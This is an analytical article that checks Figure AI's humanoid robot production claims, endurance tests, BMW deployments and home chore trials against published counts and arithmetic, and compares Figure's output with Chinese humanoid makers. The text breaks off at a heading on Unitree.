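Figure can fix a software fault by sending an update to every robot at once, but a hardware fault may require a recall, in which technicians replace a part across the fleet. If a new wrist takes two hours to fit, upgrading 1,000 robots takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. Recalls are easier while many of the robots are still with Figure's own teams, because once they are in homes, technicians have to travel or the robots have to be shipped back. Figure said in April that it had set up processes for recalls but did not say whether it had carried one out.

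Each generation also needs its own spare parts and trained technicians. Figure announced in September 2026 that it had retired the Figure 02, because maintaining the old fleet no longer made sense as the number of Figure 03s grew. According to Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), dismantling the robots would have taken enough staff time to delay the Figure 04. Instead, the company had robots jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry.

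### Nine days on a treadmill

On 19 October 2026, Adcock posted a video of a Figure 03 walking on a treadmill and said it had walked for nine days, covering 348 miles (560 km) in about 1.2 million steps. The test was a side project meant to find failures, and it was still under way. According to the South Korean newspaper report *9일째 러닝머신 걷는 로봇…560km·120만 걸음 돌파* (이, 2026), Adcock also wanted to see how long the robot could last.

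That works out to an average of 93 steps a minute at 2.6 km/h, a slow walk for a person. Figure had also estimated 1.2 million steps for the Figure 02 at BMW, but over 1,250 hours rather than the 216 on the treadmill. The treadmill steps were also longer, averaging 47 cm against about 27 cm at BMW. A household robot that took 5,000 steps a day would need 240 days to reach 1.2 million.

The 1.2-million-step test is useful evidence about wear in the legs. Robots of the same design wear in similar ways, so if one set of knees and ankles can take that many steps, other sets probably can too. But Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) noted that Figure had not said whether a single robot did all the walking, or whether it stopped for maintenance. Schock noted that Adcock had published no test protocol or maintenance log, and heise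 online (2026) reported that nothing was known about faults during the test. If technicians replaced a knee on day five, the test would be much weaker evidence that the legs are durable.

The test can say far less about how often robots in the fleet break down. Even if one robot walked for all 216 hours without a fault, it could have been lucky. If faults strike at random and a robot averages 72 hours between them, its chance of lasting 216 hours is:

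e^(−216/72) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A perfect run by one robot would be fairly strong evidence only that the average is longer than about three days. The evidence would be weaker if Figure had started several robots and shown the one that lasted longest. A nine-day run of 20 ordinary production-line robots, with every fault and repair published, would be much more informative.

The test conditions were also easier than most work. A treadmill is flat, with no stairs, toys or carpet edges to trip over. The robot carried no load and didn't use its hands. It drew power through a cable, so the test did not cover the battery, which Figure says lasts up to five hours per charge.

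In May 2026, Figure livestreamed Figure 03s sorting parcels for about 200 hours, a test closer to real work. Figure had planned to stream for eight hours but extended the run to nine days, and the robots handled 249,560 parcels, or about 1,250 an hour. Le Fil Robotique noted that they took turns, each working for three or four hours. This lets a warehouse with spare robots keep a station running while one charges or waits for repair, which a household with a single robot can't do.

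## How many robots one per hour amounts to

At one robot per hour, yearly output depends on how many hours the line runs. One eight-hour shift, five days a week for 50 weeks, would produce 2,000 robots, and two such shifts would produce 4,000. Running around the clock, every day of the year, would produce 8,760.

These are upper limits. If the line stopped for a tenth of its working hours, the totals would fall to 1,800, 3,600 and about 7,900.

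Even the highest total is well below the 12,000 robots a year that Figure gives as the capacity of its first production line. At one per hour, 12,000 robots would take 12,000 hours, and a year has only 8,760. Some coverage of the April announcement combined the two figures. Barrientos's *Figure Claims 12,000 Humanoid Robots Per Year* puts the yearly and hourly figures side by side in its headline, then describes both a rise to 24 robots a day, which would be 168 a week, and an output of 55 a week.

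*The manufacturing era of humanoid robots has arrived*, from the newsletter TWiST Ticker, makes a similar mistake in estimating that Figure could take in $600,000 a day if each robot sold for $25,000, which again assumes 24 robots a day. At 55 robots a week, a rate the newsletter also quotes, revenue would be about $196,000 a day, and only if Figure sold every robot instead of keeping most of them for its own teams.

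### Stated capacities and targets

Figure has used the number 12,000 since March 2025, sometimes for the capacity of one production line and sometimes for that of several. The post that announced BotQ gives it as the capacity of the "first generation manufacturing line" at the start and of the "initial production lines" at the end. In October 2025, Figure again referred to a single line, which would "initially" be capable of that volume.

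In March 2025, Figure used the number 100,000 to describe what its suppliers could deliver. By October, it had become a production goal of 100,000 robots over four years, an average of 25,000 a year. The first line, running at full capacity for all four years, would make only 48,000.

The 50,000 robots a year that Diamandis reported in Metatrends was the capacity of BotQ's four production lines "when fully ramped". He visited by early February, since RDCO's *Moonshots EP 229* (2026), a summary of the podcast episode he recorded there, is dated 11 February. Two days later, TBPN Digest published the interview in which Adcock said BotQ was finishing a robot every three hours. Even running around the clock, BotQ would make 2,920 robots a year at that pace, so the capacity Diamandis reported was at least 17 times what the factory was then producing.

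Adcock himself gave a lower number in a Moonshots interview published on November 16, saying BotQ could build about 40,000 robots a year at full rate, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. In the spring he told Sourcery that Figure planned to build thousands of robots in 2026, then tens and hundreds of thousands a year, and eventually a million. Building a million a year would mean finishing one every 32 seconds around the clock.

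The table shows how many robots BotQ would have to finish in each working hour to reach these volumes. The demonstrated rate is one.

| Volume | One shift | Two shifts | Without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 a year (first line) | 6 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 25,000 a year (average for 100,000 in four years) | 12.5 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 40,000 a year (Adcock, November 2026) | 20 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 50,000 a year (Diamandis, February 2026) | 25 | 12.5 | 5.7 |

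Because production started slowly, output would have to rise steeply to reach the goal of 100,000 robots in four years. Suppose Figure built 1,700 robots in the first year, about what 55 a week would have produced by mid-October 2026. Output would then have to grow about 3.5-fold every year, to roughly 6,000, 21,000 and 72,000. The final year's output would exceed both capacities claimed for BotQ, so Figure would need another factory. Diamandis wrote that Adcock was already planning one.

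### What "full rate" assumes

The published account of Adcock's 40,000 figure doesn't include working hours, cycle time or the number of lines. The figure can't be based on the April rate, because a factory that finishes one robot an hour couldn't reach 40,000 even by running around the clock. "Full rate" must therefore mean a faster line, more lines, or both.

One set of assumptions fits all three capacities quite well. In the February interview, Adcock expected BotQ to reach one robot every 30 minutes within a few months. A line at that pace, working 24 hours a day on weekdays for 50 weeks, runs for 6,000 hours and makes 12,000 robots. Four such lines make 48,000, close to the number Diamandis reported. If they lose a sixth of their hours to stoppages, they make 40,000:

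4 lines × 2 robots an hour × 5,000 hours = 40,000 robots

This is a reconstruction, and other combinations would work. For example, a single line on two shifts would reach 12,000 if it finished a robot every 20 minutes. The plural "production lines" in the March 2025 post also raises a problem, because if the 12,000 already covered several lines, there is no reason to multiply it by four. If only one of Diamandis's four lines builds whole robots, that line would have to finish one about every 13 minutes, day and night, to make 40,000.

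Whatever the arrangement, making 40,000 robots a year would take far more parts and people than BotQ is known to have had. At 30 actuators per robot, the factory would need 1.2 million actuators a year, or one every 26 seconds around the clock. The 9,000 or so actuators that Figure had produced by the end of April 2026 would last less than three days. Adcock put the staff on the campus at 700 to 800 in November, including engineers. That is not many more than the 630 or so needed to run April's workstations around the clock, and a factory making four or five times as many robots an hour would presumably need more workstations.

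In April, Figure called one robot an hour the cycle time "needed for our Figure 03 production targets", which suggests a more modest plan for the current robot. If that is the pace of the whole factory, the targets for this model are at most 8,760 a year. They could easily be lower, since building the "thousands" Adcock mentioned for 2026 would require only one or two shifts a day. The larger capacities would then apply to BotQ once it has more equipment and is perhaps building a later robot.

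### Counts of finished robots

Figure doesn't publish monthly production, so any estimate of its output has to combine statements that count different things. The date of the 1,000th robot matters most. AlgeriaTech, an Algerian technology site, reported that Adcock announced the milestone on 23 July 2026. This agrees with Schock's July date and means that Figure reached 1,000 robots more than three months before the November company meeting.

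| Date in 2026 | Statement | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | One robot every three hours, with one every 30 minutes expected in a few months | A current pace and a forecast | Adcock, in TBPN Digest |
| 29 April | Over 350 | Robots handed over by the factory, including to Figure's own teams | Figure |
| Same week | 55 robots "this week" | Planned output for one week | Figure, quoted by TWiST Ticker |
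| 19 June | More than 700 | Probably all Figure 03s built to date | A chart from Adcock |
| 23 July | The 1,000th Figure 03 | Robots manufactured | Adcock, reported by AlgeriaTech |
| 16 November | "Well over a thousand" | Robots on Figure's campus | Adcock, reported by Modern Robotics & A.I. |

A count of the robots on campus may be lower or higher than the number produced, because it leaves out robots that have gone to customers and can include prototypes and older models. RDCO's summary of the February visit, for instance, describes hundreds of robots on test stands and production lines. Some were presumably unfinished and others may have been Figure 02s, so the description is weak evidence of how many Figure 03s the factory had completed.

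Koetsier's figure of about 150 robots shipped in 2025 is an estimate from Omdia, an outside research firm, according to AlgeriaTech. The evidence for the period before April is mostly estimates, while from April to July there are totals from Figure and its chief executive.

### The rate against the counts

Figure built about 650 robots between the end of April and the completion of its 1,000th. If it finished that robot the day before Adcock announced it, this took 84 days. The average was then 7.7 robots a day, or about 11 per weekday.

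Nonstop production at one robot an hour would have made 2,016 robots in the same 12 weeks. BotQ made about a third of that. One eight-hour shift on each of the 60 weekdays would have made 480, fewer than BotQ made. BotQ's output is consistent with finishing one robot an hour for about 11 hours every weekday.

It also fits the plan Figure announced with the hourly rate. Twelve weeks at 55 robots a week would have produced 660, almost exactly the number Figure went on to produce. Both the press reports and Figure's "24x" drew attention away from the weekly figure, which predicted output much better. Over a full year, 55 a week would be about 2,900 robots, roughly a quarter of the first line's stated capacity and 7% of the 40,000.

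The line may have worked 11-hour days, but other explanations also fit the output. It could have run two full shifts and lost about a third of its time to frequent stoppages, or run two shifts at a steady pace of one robot every 87 minutes. Assembly could also have kept up the hourly rate for more than 11 hours a day while repairs and retesting limited the number signed off. Without a published shift schedule, it is impossible to tell which happened, but in each case BotQ finished about 55 robots a week.

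The counts are also slightly imprecise. "Over 350" could mean 390, which would reduce the increase to 610, or 51 a week. Figure's April count was of robots delivered, but its July count was of robots manufactured. If another 50 had been finished but not delivered by the end of April, the increase would fall to 560, or about 47 a week. Either correction would move the weekly rate further from 168.

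Running nonstop at one robot per hour, the line would have made the 650 robots in 27 days and stood idle for the other eight weeks. If those 27 days had come straight after the April post, Figure would have reached its 1,000th robot around 26 May. That is very unlikely, because Adcock's June chart still showed a little over 700 robots more than three weeks after that. A late burst of production is harder to rule out, but the last 300 or so robots took another 33 days, or about nine a day, which is far below the 24 a day that the hourly rate implies.

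The June chart doesn't show clearly whether production was speeding up. If its value is exactly 700, production rose from 48 robots a week before 19 June to 64 a week afterwards. If the value is 750, the rate was nearly constant, at 55 a week before and 53 after.

Adcock's other forecasts for this period probably did not come true. He told Sourcery that Figure had set a production record in March and aimed to triple it by May. If Figure made 120 robots in March, as Koetsier estimated, tripling that would have meant 360 in May. At 55 a week, May output was about 240, twice the March estimate. Adcock had also expected Figure to reach one robot every 30 minutes within a few months of February, which would have meant 110 a week in the same working hours.

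Output probably more than tripled between February and the end of April, from about 15 robots a week to 55. This assumes that Adcock was counting only working hours when he gave the February rate as one robot every three hours. If he was counting all 168 hours in a week, output had not risen, because 55 robots a week is also about one every three hours.

### Whether production grew 24-fold

The same approach can test Figure's claim of a 24-fold increase in under 120 days. If production really had grown from one robot a day to 24, the robots made along the way would show up in the total. For growth at a constant percentage each day, the number made is:

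robots made = days × (final daily rate − starting daily rate) ÷ ln(final rate ÷ starting rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Growth from one to 24 a day over 120 days gives:

120 × (24 − 1) ÷ ln 24 ≈ 870 robots

Growth from one to eight a day gives:

120 × (8 − 1) ÷ ln 8 ≈ 400 robots

Figure had delivered just over 350 robots, including any Figure 03s it made in 2025, which is much closer to the eightfold result. The monthly doubling that Koetsier described would mean a 16-fold increase over four months and about 650 robots, which is also too many. A ramp shorter than 120 days lowers the totals, but not enough. Over 100 days, growth to 24 a day would still produce more than 700.

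The calculation assumes smooth growth, but a factory can also improve in jumps. A line that made one robot a day for 110 days and then 24 a day for ten would have made 350. The total alone therefore can't rule out a 24-fold increase at the end, but two other pieces of evidence do. Under this scenario, BotQ would have made only about 90 robots from January to March, while Koetsier's estimates for February and March alone add up to 180. More importantly, Figure planned to make 55 robots in the week it announced the new rate, and a factory making 24 a day would pass 55 on the third day.

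Actual output therefore rose about eightfold, from seven robots a week to 55, or 11-fold if "one a day" meant five a week, with weekends off.

This conclusion would be wrong if Figure left a large number of finished robots out of both the April and July totals. Serial numbers from robots in the field, or a monthly production record, would settle the question. A record of, say, 500 robots finished in one month would show that BotQ had sustained close to nonstop hourly production for that month, whatever it averaged over the summer.

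### After the 1,000th robot

If BotQ had kept building 55 robots a week after July, its total would have reached about 1,900 by 16 November. Adcock's "well over a thousand" would be an oddly modest description of that total, especially since he had celebrated the 1,000th with a golden robot. Figure also does not seem to have announced a 1,500th robot, which it would have built in late September at that rate, and Koetsier was still reporting the 1,000th as a milestone in November.

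Output probably slowed, but the evidence is far from conclusive. Adcock was talking about robots on the campus, so his description would also fit if Figure had built 1,900 and sent 500 elsewhere, leaving 1,400. The lack of an announcement is also weak evidence, because companies tend to announce their thousandth unit and then wait for a much larger round number. If production continued at the summer's pace, Figure would finish 2026 with about 2,300 Figure 03s, just enough to meet Adcock's forecast of thousands.

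The next robot, the Figure 04, is a plausible reason for a slowdown, because by May Figure was already preparing to replace the Figure 03. On 13 May, two weeks after Figure announced the hourly rate, Adcock said the Figure 04's design was final and component deliveries had begun, according to Gasgoo's *Figure Founder* (2026). Traders Union reported that the robot had passed its critical design review, the formal check that a design is ready before a company commits to making it. Koetsier's November description of the Figure 04 as fully designed came about six months after Adcock's announcement.

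A company in that position has good reasons to limit production. Each additional Figure 03 uses labour and parts for a model that may soon be out of date. Figure retired the Figure 02 less than a year after unveiling its successor, and a Figure 03 built in late 2026 could have a similarly short life. The changeover also needs many of the same people, since manufacturing engineers have to design new fixtures, test new moulds, and write new assembly instructions and test programs. Adcock called the Figure 04 the company's biggest leap between generations, which suggests that much of the Figure 03 equipment won't carry over.

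But the timing fits only loosely. Components delivered in May were probably for prototypes, which engineers can build away from the main line. A factory normally stops making the old model shortly before it starts on the new one, and as of early December Adcock had not given a date for unveiling the Figure 04. Stopping early would also waste parts. Sourcery reported in the spring that Figure already had parts in house for the thousands of robots it planned to build that year.

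Figure may have needed fewer additional robots. In April, it justified higher production partly by the data a larger fleet would collect for Helix. By November, Koetsier was describing a model trained on 37.5 million videos from a platform with 210,000 weekly uploaders, which can supply more data without more robots. Adcock said in September that Figure's effort to bring robots into homes was "largely constrained by data and compute", and he had told Sourcery that humanoids were an intelligence problem rather than a manufacturing one. A company that believes this has little reason to run its factory at full speed until the software is ready. Nothing Figure has published shows whether the reduced need for robots or the Figure 04 contributed more to any slowdown, and the two would reinforce each other.

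Figure will not automatically be able to build the Figure 04 at the same hourly rate, because workers will have to learn to assemble a new robot and new parts will bring new faults. Production of the Figure 03 took about six and a half months to reach 55 robots a week after the robot's unveiling in October 2025. If Figure unveils the Figure 04 in January 2027 and production takes as long, it will reach that pace around mid-July.

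## Where the robots go, and whether there is demand for them

Most of the Figure 03s that BotQ has built are probably still on Figure's campus. Adcock said in November 2026 that "well over a thousand" robots were there. Few of those could have been Figure 02s, because Figure had destroyed most of that fleet by the end of September. Even if BotQ had kept up its summer pace and built about 1,900 Figure 03s by that November, more than half would have been on campus.

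Figure did not say in April how many robots went to each of the four uses it named: research, data collection, housework and commercial development.

In June, when his chart showed just over 700 robots, Adcock said the company needed storage space for them. BotQ may have been building robots faster than Figure's teams could put them to use. The remark may also have reflected an ordinary need for space, since 700 person-sized robots need somewhere to stand and charge even if all of them work every day.

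Some of the robots are probably idle, given the number of staff. By November the campus had 700 to 800 employees, so there was more than one robot per employee, even counting those who never work with robots. Collecting data also takes human labour. For example, after a robot tidies a room, someone has to scatter the toys again before the next attempt. Figure's software helps by coordinating robots without a person directing each one, but people still have to reset the rooms.

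### Two jobs at BMW

The carmaker BMW is Figure's best-documented customer. The two companies announced a commercial agreement in January 2024 for work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. They disclosed neither the price nor the duration, according to Fortune (2025).

In February 2025, Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson, Steve Wilson, told Fortune that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at a time, and that it was practising outside production hours. The robot moved to live production in March, about 14 months after the agreement, and still did only one task, which was to pick up sheet-metal parts with both hands and place them on a fixture, where other machines welded them together.

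Wilson would not say whether BMW had one Figure robot or several taking turns. A video Adcock posted shows a second robot standing idle beside the first. Figure did not respond to Fortune's questions about the difference between the two accounts.

The totals that Figure later published fit BMW's description. Figure's robots loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. The parts went into more than 30,000 cars, or about three per car. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks, which is about as long as the "six months of daily runtime" in a company statement quoted by Assembly Magazine. Two robots working at the same time would have reached 1,250 hours in three months.

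Figure called the project an 11-month deployment, while BMW counts ten months. The work totaled about 1,240 hours, or 31 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. Ten-hour shifts every weekday for ten months would come to more than 2,000 hours, so both periods must include testing or shorter days.

In June 2026, BMW announced a different job for the Figure 03 at the same plant. According to BMW press officer Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot picks them out and places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automated train or mobile robot then takes the trolley to the assembly workers. This is harder than loading the welding fixture, because the robot has to find each part in a jumble and place it in the right order.

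BMW said this kind of sorting is common in car plants, so a robot that did it well could be used in many of them. But BMW did not say how many robots it was using, what it was paying or how long the project would last. It said development was continuing at both Spartanburg and Figure, which suggests that the robot was still being trained for the job.

The only robot count comes from Sacra, which reported that Figure had deployed 40 Figure 03s at the plant. BMW's announcement does not confirm this number, which would be a large increase from one robot at a time. Even if it is correct, 40 robots are 4% of the first 1,000 and less than a week's production at the summer rate of 55.

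BMW's return for a second project is good evidence that it found the first worthwhile. But BMW described the Figure 02's work as a completed pilot, and did not say that the Figure 03 would take over the body-shop job. So the most successful customer work Figure has documented does not seem to have become a permanent job for a robot.

Jobs like that one would absorb BotQ's output slowly. If each job uses one robot, Figure would need to start 55 jobs a week, or about 2,900 a year. Spare robots and multi-shift operation would reduce the number of jobs needed somewhat, and later installations should take less than 14 months to reach production. Even so, Figure would need to make far more sales than it has shown so far.

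### Other customers and partners

Modern Robotics & A.I. names one other customer, Catalyst Brands, the American retail group that owns the department store chain JCPenney, but doesn't give the number of robots or hours worked. Figure also credits the Figure 02 with the company's "first logistics deployment", but doesn't name the customer in that post.

In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced that Brookfield, a property investor that owns more than 100,000 homes worldwide, would help it build a large training dataset. Brookfield also invested in Figure's 2025 funding round. It is large enough that it could become an important customer, but its help with data collection is not an order for robots.

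### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure has published much more detail about its home trials than about its commercial work. In September 2026, Adcock (2026) announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test whether its robots could work in unfamiliar places, and he posted four hours of video. The robots ran Helix 2.5, a new version of the company's AI model. Their chores were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels.

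The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. The rules were strict, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and making a bed meant pulling the pillows and bedding into place and leaving them flat. Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. It used the same saved version of the model for each task throughout, without adjusting it to any home.

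Figure calls this "zero-shot" performance, which usually means succeeding at a task without prior examples. Here the term applies only to the homes and objects, because Figure had already trained the robots to tidy rooms, make beds and fold towels elsewhere. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding in the trials did not appear in that chore-specific training data. The result is evidence that a robot can do a familiar chore in an unfamiliar house, but not that it could do a chore it had never practised, such as cleaning a bath.

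For comparison, Figure trained a second model on the same chore data but without Index, its large collection of human behaviour. That model succeeded in 9% of trials. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reported that the evaluation was blind, which normally means that the judges don't know which model is controlling the robot.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. If the 420 trials were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be:

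1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 420) ≈ 0.05, or five percentage points

The true margin of error is somewhat wider, because the trials averaged 14 per home and those in the same home resemble one another. A bigger weakness is that Figure chose the homes and chores and ran the test itself. Still, a company that wanted only to impress probably would not have published a 44% failure rate.

If a household asked for all three chores every day, and each had a 56% chance of success, all three would go right on only about 18% of days (0.56³). For an even chance of a month without failures, the robot would need to complete 99.2% of chores, which would require its failure rate to fall about 57-fold.

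The comparison is a little harsh, because Figure's scoring counts a room with one toy left on the floor as a failure, while a parent might accept it. The robots can also recover from mistakes. In one video, a robot missed its last object, changed its angle and tried again, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, though speed matters less if nobody is waiting.

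The trials were a large advance on Figure's earlier work. In unfamiliar homes, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often as its predecessor, Helix 02, did at a single site where Figure had already collected training data, and needed half as much chore-specific data. But the results leave "a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work", as Salvador (2026) concluded in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

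### When a household could have one

In the Moonshots interview published on 16 November 2026, Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot would be able to do several hours of chores in any home in less than six months (by mid-May 2027), perhaps sooner, but stressed that he could not promise it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that consumer sales would come only after Figure had proved the robots safe and reliable, and that customers would probably lease them.

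The rent would depend heavily on how long each robot lasts. Adcock aims to build each one for $20,000 to $30,000. At $30,000, Figure would have to charge $500 a month to recover the cost over five years, $833 over three years, or $1,667 over 18 months, the upper end of the interval Adcock has given between hardware generations. These amounts leave out servicing, software and profit. If a human cleaner charged $30 an hour, $833 would buy almost 28 hours of cleaning a month.

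*Forbes* criticised statements like Adcock's timetable in an October 2026 profile. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the magazine argued that a wide gap remained between what the robots could do and what Adcock said they would do next. The BMW "fleet" of February 2025 and the shortage of data on customers support this criticism.

Adcock has answered similar doubts with demonstrations. On 18 November, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing its own humanoid, said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged. He gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple after someone moved the table. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Adcock posted a short video five days later in which a Figure 03 picked up an apple and found it again after someone moved the table. The video addresses Musk's example, but a count of robots in paid work would be a better answer to *Forbes*. Nobody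 outside Figure has tested its home demonstrations.

### The Gruendel lawsuit

Safety concerns could delay home leases even if the robots become good at chores. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives, including Adcock, that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

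A Figure spokesperson said that the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., none of the claims had been tested at trial as of early December 2026.

The suit came a month after Figure unveiled the Figure 03, so Gruendel's warnings probably concerned earlier robots or the new one while it was still in development. Figure has since emphasised the Figure 03's soft covering, which spreads the force of a knock and helps prevent pinched fingers but does not make the motors weaker. A robot strong enough to carry its own weight up a ladder could hurt a child if its software misjudged a movement.

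A verdict might not settle how dangerous the robots are, because the court could decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel without ruling on whether his warnings were right. A household deciding whether to lease a Figure 03 would learn more from published measurements of how hard it can hit or squeeze a person and how reliably it stops.

### The case for building before there are customers

Figure has a reason to build robots that nobody has ordered. In April, it described each one as "a data-collection engine, a development tool, and a vessel for commercial deployment". A larger fleet gathers more data and exposes rarer faults. The data and repairs improve the robots, which attracts customers. If this is right, the robots on the campus are more like development equipment than unsold stock.

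The weakest part of the argument is now the claim about data. Since the April announcement, Figure has begun to rely on videos of people for much of its training. It planned to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success*. The videos go into Index, the collection behind the jump from 9% to 56%. In September, Index was gaining about 35 minutes of human experience a second, 腾讯科技 reported. By November, it was gaining 81 minutes a second from contributors in 112 countries, according to Koetsier.

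The table compares these rates with the hours that Figure's robots could record.

| Source | Hours of experience a day |
|---|---|
| 350 robots, eight hours each | 2,800 |
| 1,000 robots, eight hours each | 8,000 |
| 1,000 robots, without a stop | 24,000 |
| Index, September 2026 | 50,400 |
| Index, November 2026 | about 117,000 |

At the November rate, Figure would need about 14,600 robots working eight hours a day to match Index. The billion dollars it is spending on human video would build about 33,000 robots at $30,000 each. If each of the first 1,000 Figure 03s cost "well under $100,000", as Sourcery reported, they cost less than $100 million altogether, less than a tenth of that billion.

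However, an hour of video is less useful than an hour of robot data. A camera on a person's head does not record how hard the fingers press or how a Figure 03's joints must move to copy them, and the video includes none of the robot's own mistakes. Helix 2.5 still needed examples of each chore in addition to Index, although fewer than Helix 02 did.

Figure's experiment kept the chore data the same and added human video, so it measured only what the video contributes. To test the argument for a large fleet, the company would have to keep the video the same and compare models trained on data from, say, 100 robots and 1,000. No such comparison appears to be public. Figure also reported that success rises predictably as it adds human video, which it calls a scaling law. If the pattern continues, the value of another thousand robots as data collectors will keep falling.

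A fleet is still useful for measuring progress, which engineers can't do with video. Suppose they want to know whether a new version of Helix has raised the success rate from 56% to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 2,400 trials of each version. At ten minutes per trial, including resetting the room, the 4,800 trials would take 800 robot-hours, or one eight-hour day for 100 robots. Such testing is a good reason to have a few hundred robots, but a weaker reason to have thousands.

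The argument about rare faults is sound, but it applies only to robots that are running, not to any in storage. Robots on a campus also encounter fewer pets, wet floors and toddlers than robots in homes. Some of what engineers learn about the Figure 03's hardware will no longer apply once they switch to the Figure 04.

Researchers disagree about whether more data of any kind will make humanoids good enough to sell widely. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, quoted two doubters. Jonathan Hurst of the rival humanoid maker Agility Robotics called the idea fundamentally flawed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that the methods that worked for language do not work for robotics. According to the report, today's most advanced robots can do complex tasks covered by their training data but are likely to fail at anything outside it.

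Helix 2.5 is evidence against the strongest form of these doubts, because adding data made the robots far better in homes they had never entered. It does not address the criticism about new tasks. The report also described an early sign of progress on new tasks, in which a model from the startup Physical Intelligence nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, something it had not learned to do.

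Even a much better Helix would not guarantee enough customers for BotQ's output. Buyers also have to be willing to pay the robot's price to get the chore done, accept the risk of injury and have somewhere for the robot to work. BMW's second project suggests that improvement can bring a customer back, but one returning customer is weak evidence of demand for thousands of robots a year.

### What happened to the Figure 02

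Figure began retiring its previous model, the Figure 02, after it released the Figure 03, when the BMW robots returned to headquarters. By 30 September 2026, most of the Figure 02 fleet was gone and a few robots remained in storage.

Figure chose to melt the old Figure 02 robots partly to protect the designs of its actuators and other hardware. It couldn't find a foundry in the United States or Mexico that would let robots with lithium-ion batteries jump into its equipment, so it shipped them to Imatra, Finland. Figure then had the recovered metal made into souvenirs and sold them online. The decision to melt the robots means that Figure did not expect them to earn enough from customers to justify maintaining them. It doesn't prove that nobody would have bought a used one, since Figure had reasons not to sell.

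The same could happen to any Figure 03s that have no customer when the Figure 04 arrives. Figure can afford to scrap 1,000 of them. It had more than $2 billion in cash in November, according to Koetsier, and 1,000 robots that cost less than $100,000 each would add up to less than 5% of that. But building 40,000 a year without buyers would cost $800 million a year, even at $20,000 each.

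## How production at Chinese humanoid makers compares

Chinese companies build most of the world's humanoid robots. The largest, AgiBot, shipped about 1,000 robots every 19 days in the first nine months of 2026, while Figure took until late July to finish its 1,000th Figure 03. Many of the robots AgiBot calls humanoids are much smaller than a Figure 03 or have wheels instead of legs.

### Comparing like with like

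A fair comparison covers the same period for every company, counts robots built or shipped rather than capacity or orders, and matches robots of similar size and purpose. In March 2025, Figure put the capacity of its first production line at 12,000 robots a year, but it shipped only about 150 that year. Unitree, AgiBot's main Chinese rival, shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in the same year. Comparing Figure's capacity with Unitree's shipments would make Figure look twice as big as Unitree.

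A smaller robot needs weaker motors, a smaller battery and less metal. Replacing the legs with a wheeled base removes about a dozen actuators and makes balancing much easier.

Whether the definition of a humanoid includes wheeled robots could change the 2025 ranking. The research firm Omdia put AgiBot first with 5,168 robots and Unitree second with 4,200 (TechNode, 2026). AgiBot had begun mass-producing two models that year, the half-size X2 and the wheeled G2 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). If 1,000 of AgiBot's robots had wheels (an invented number), it would have shipped 4,168 with legs, and Unitree would rank first.

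Unitree (宇树科技) still claimed first place in its stock market listing prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026). Its count of more than 5,500 robots excludes wheeled ones. A ranking of adult-sized robots alone would look different again, because both companies sell many half-size ones.

### AgiBot

AgiBot, a Shanghai startup, sells the full-size A series, the half-size X series and the wheeled G series. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, estimated that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly twice Omdia's estimate for the whole of 2025. In the third quarter AgiBot accounted for 28.8% of the just over 16,000 robots shipped worldwide, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), a Russian report on Counterpoint's data. That is about 4,600 robots, slightly fewer than AgiBot's average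 of 4,850 a quarter in the first half, even though the market as a whole kept growing.

AgiBot said it had built 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Omdia's estimate for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the next nine months add up to about 19,500. The close match is good evidence that AgiBot builds on this scale, though it would be weaker if the research firms got their numbers from AgiBot.

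Many X2s go to Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances. AgiBot has also put more than 300 robots to work at a Chimelong theme park in southern China and 100 as shopping guides in the British supermarket chain ASDA, Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reported. The theme park alone has over seven times as many robots as the 40 Figure 03s that Sacra reported at BMW. Chimelong could have nearly 1,000 by the end of the year, according to INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). At a factory in Nanchang, G2s test tablet computers on the production line.

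AgiBot took in almost 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or about 206,000 yuan ($30,000) for each humanoid it shipped. This is a rough upper limit on the average price of its humanoids, which would be lower if other products, such as its four-legged robots, brought in much of the revenue.

### Unitree

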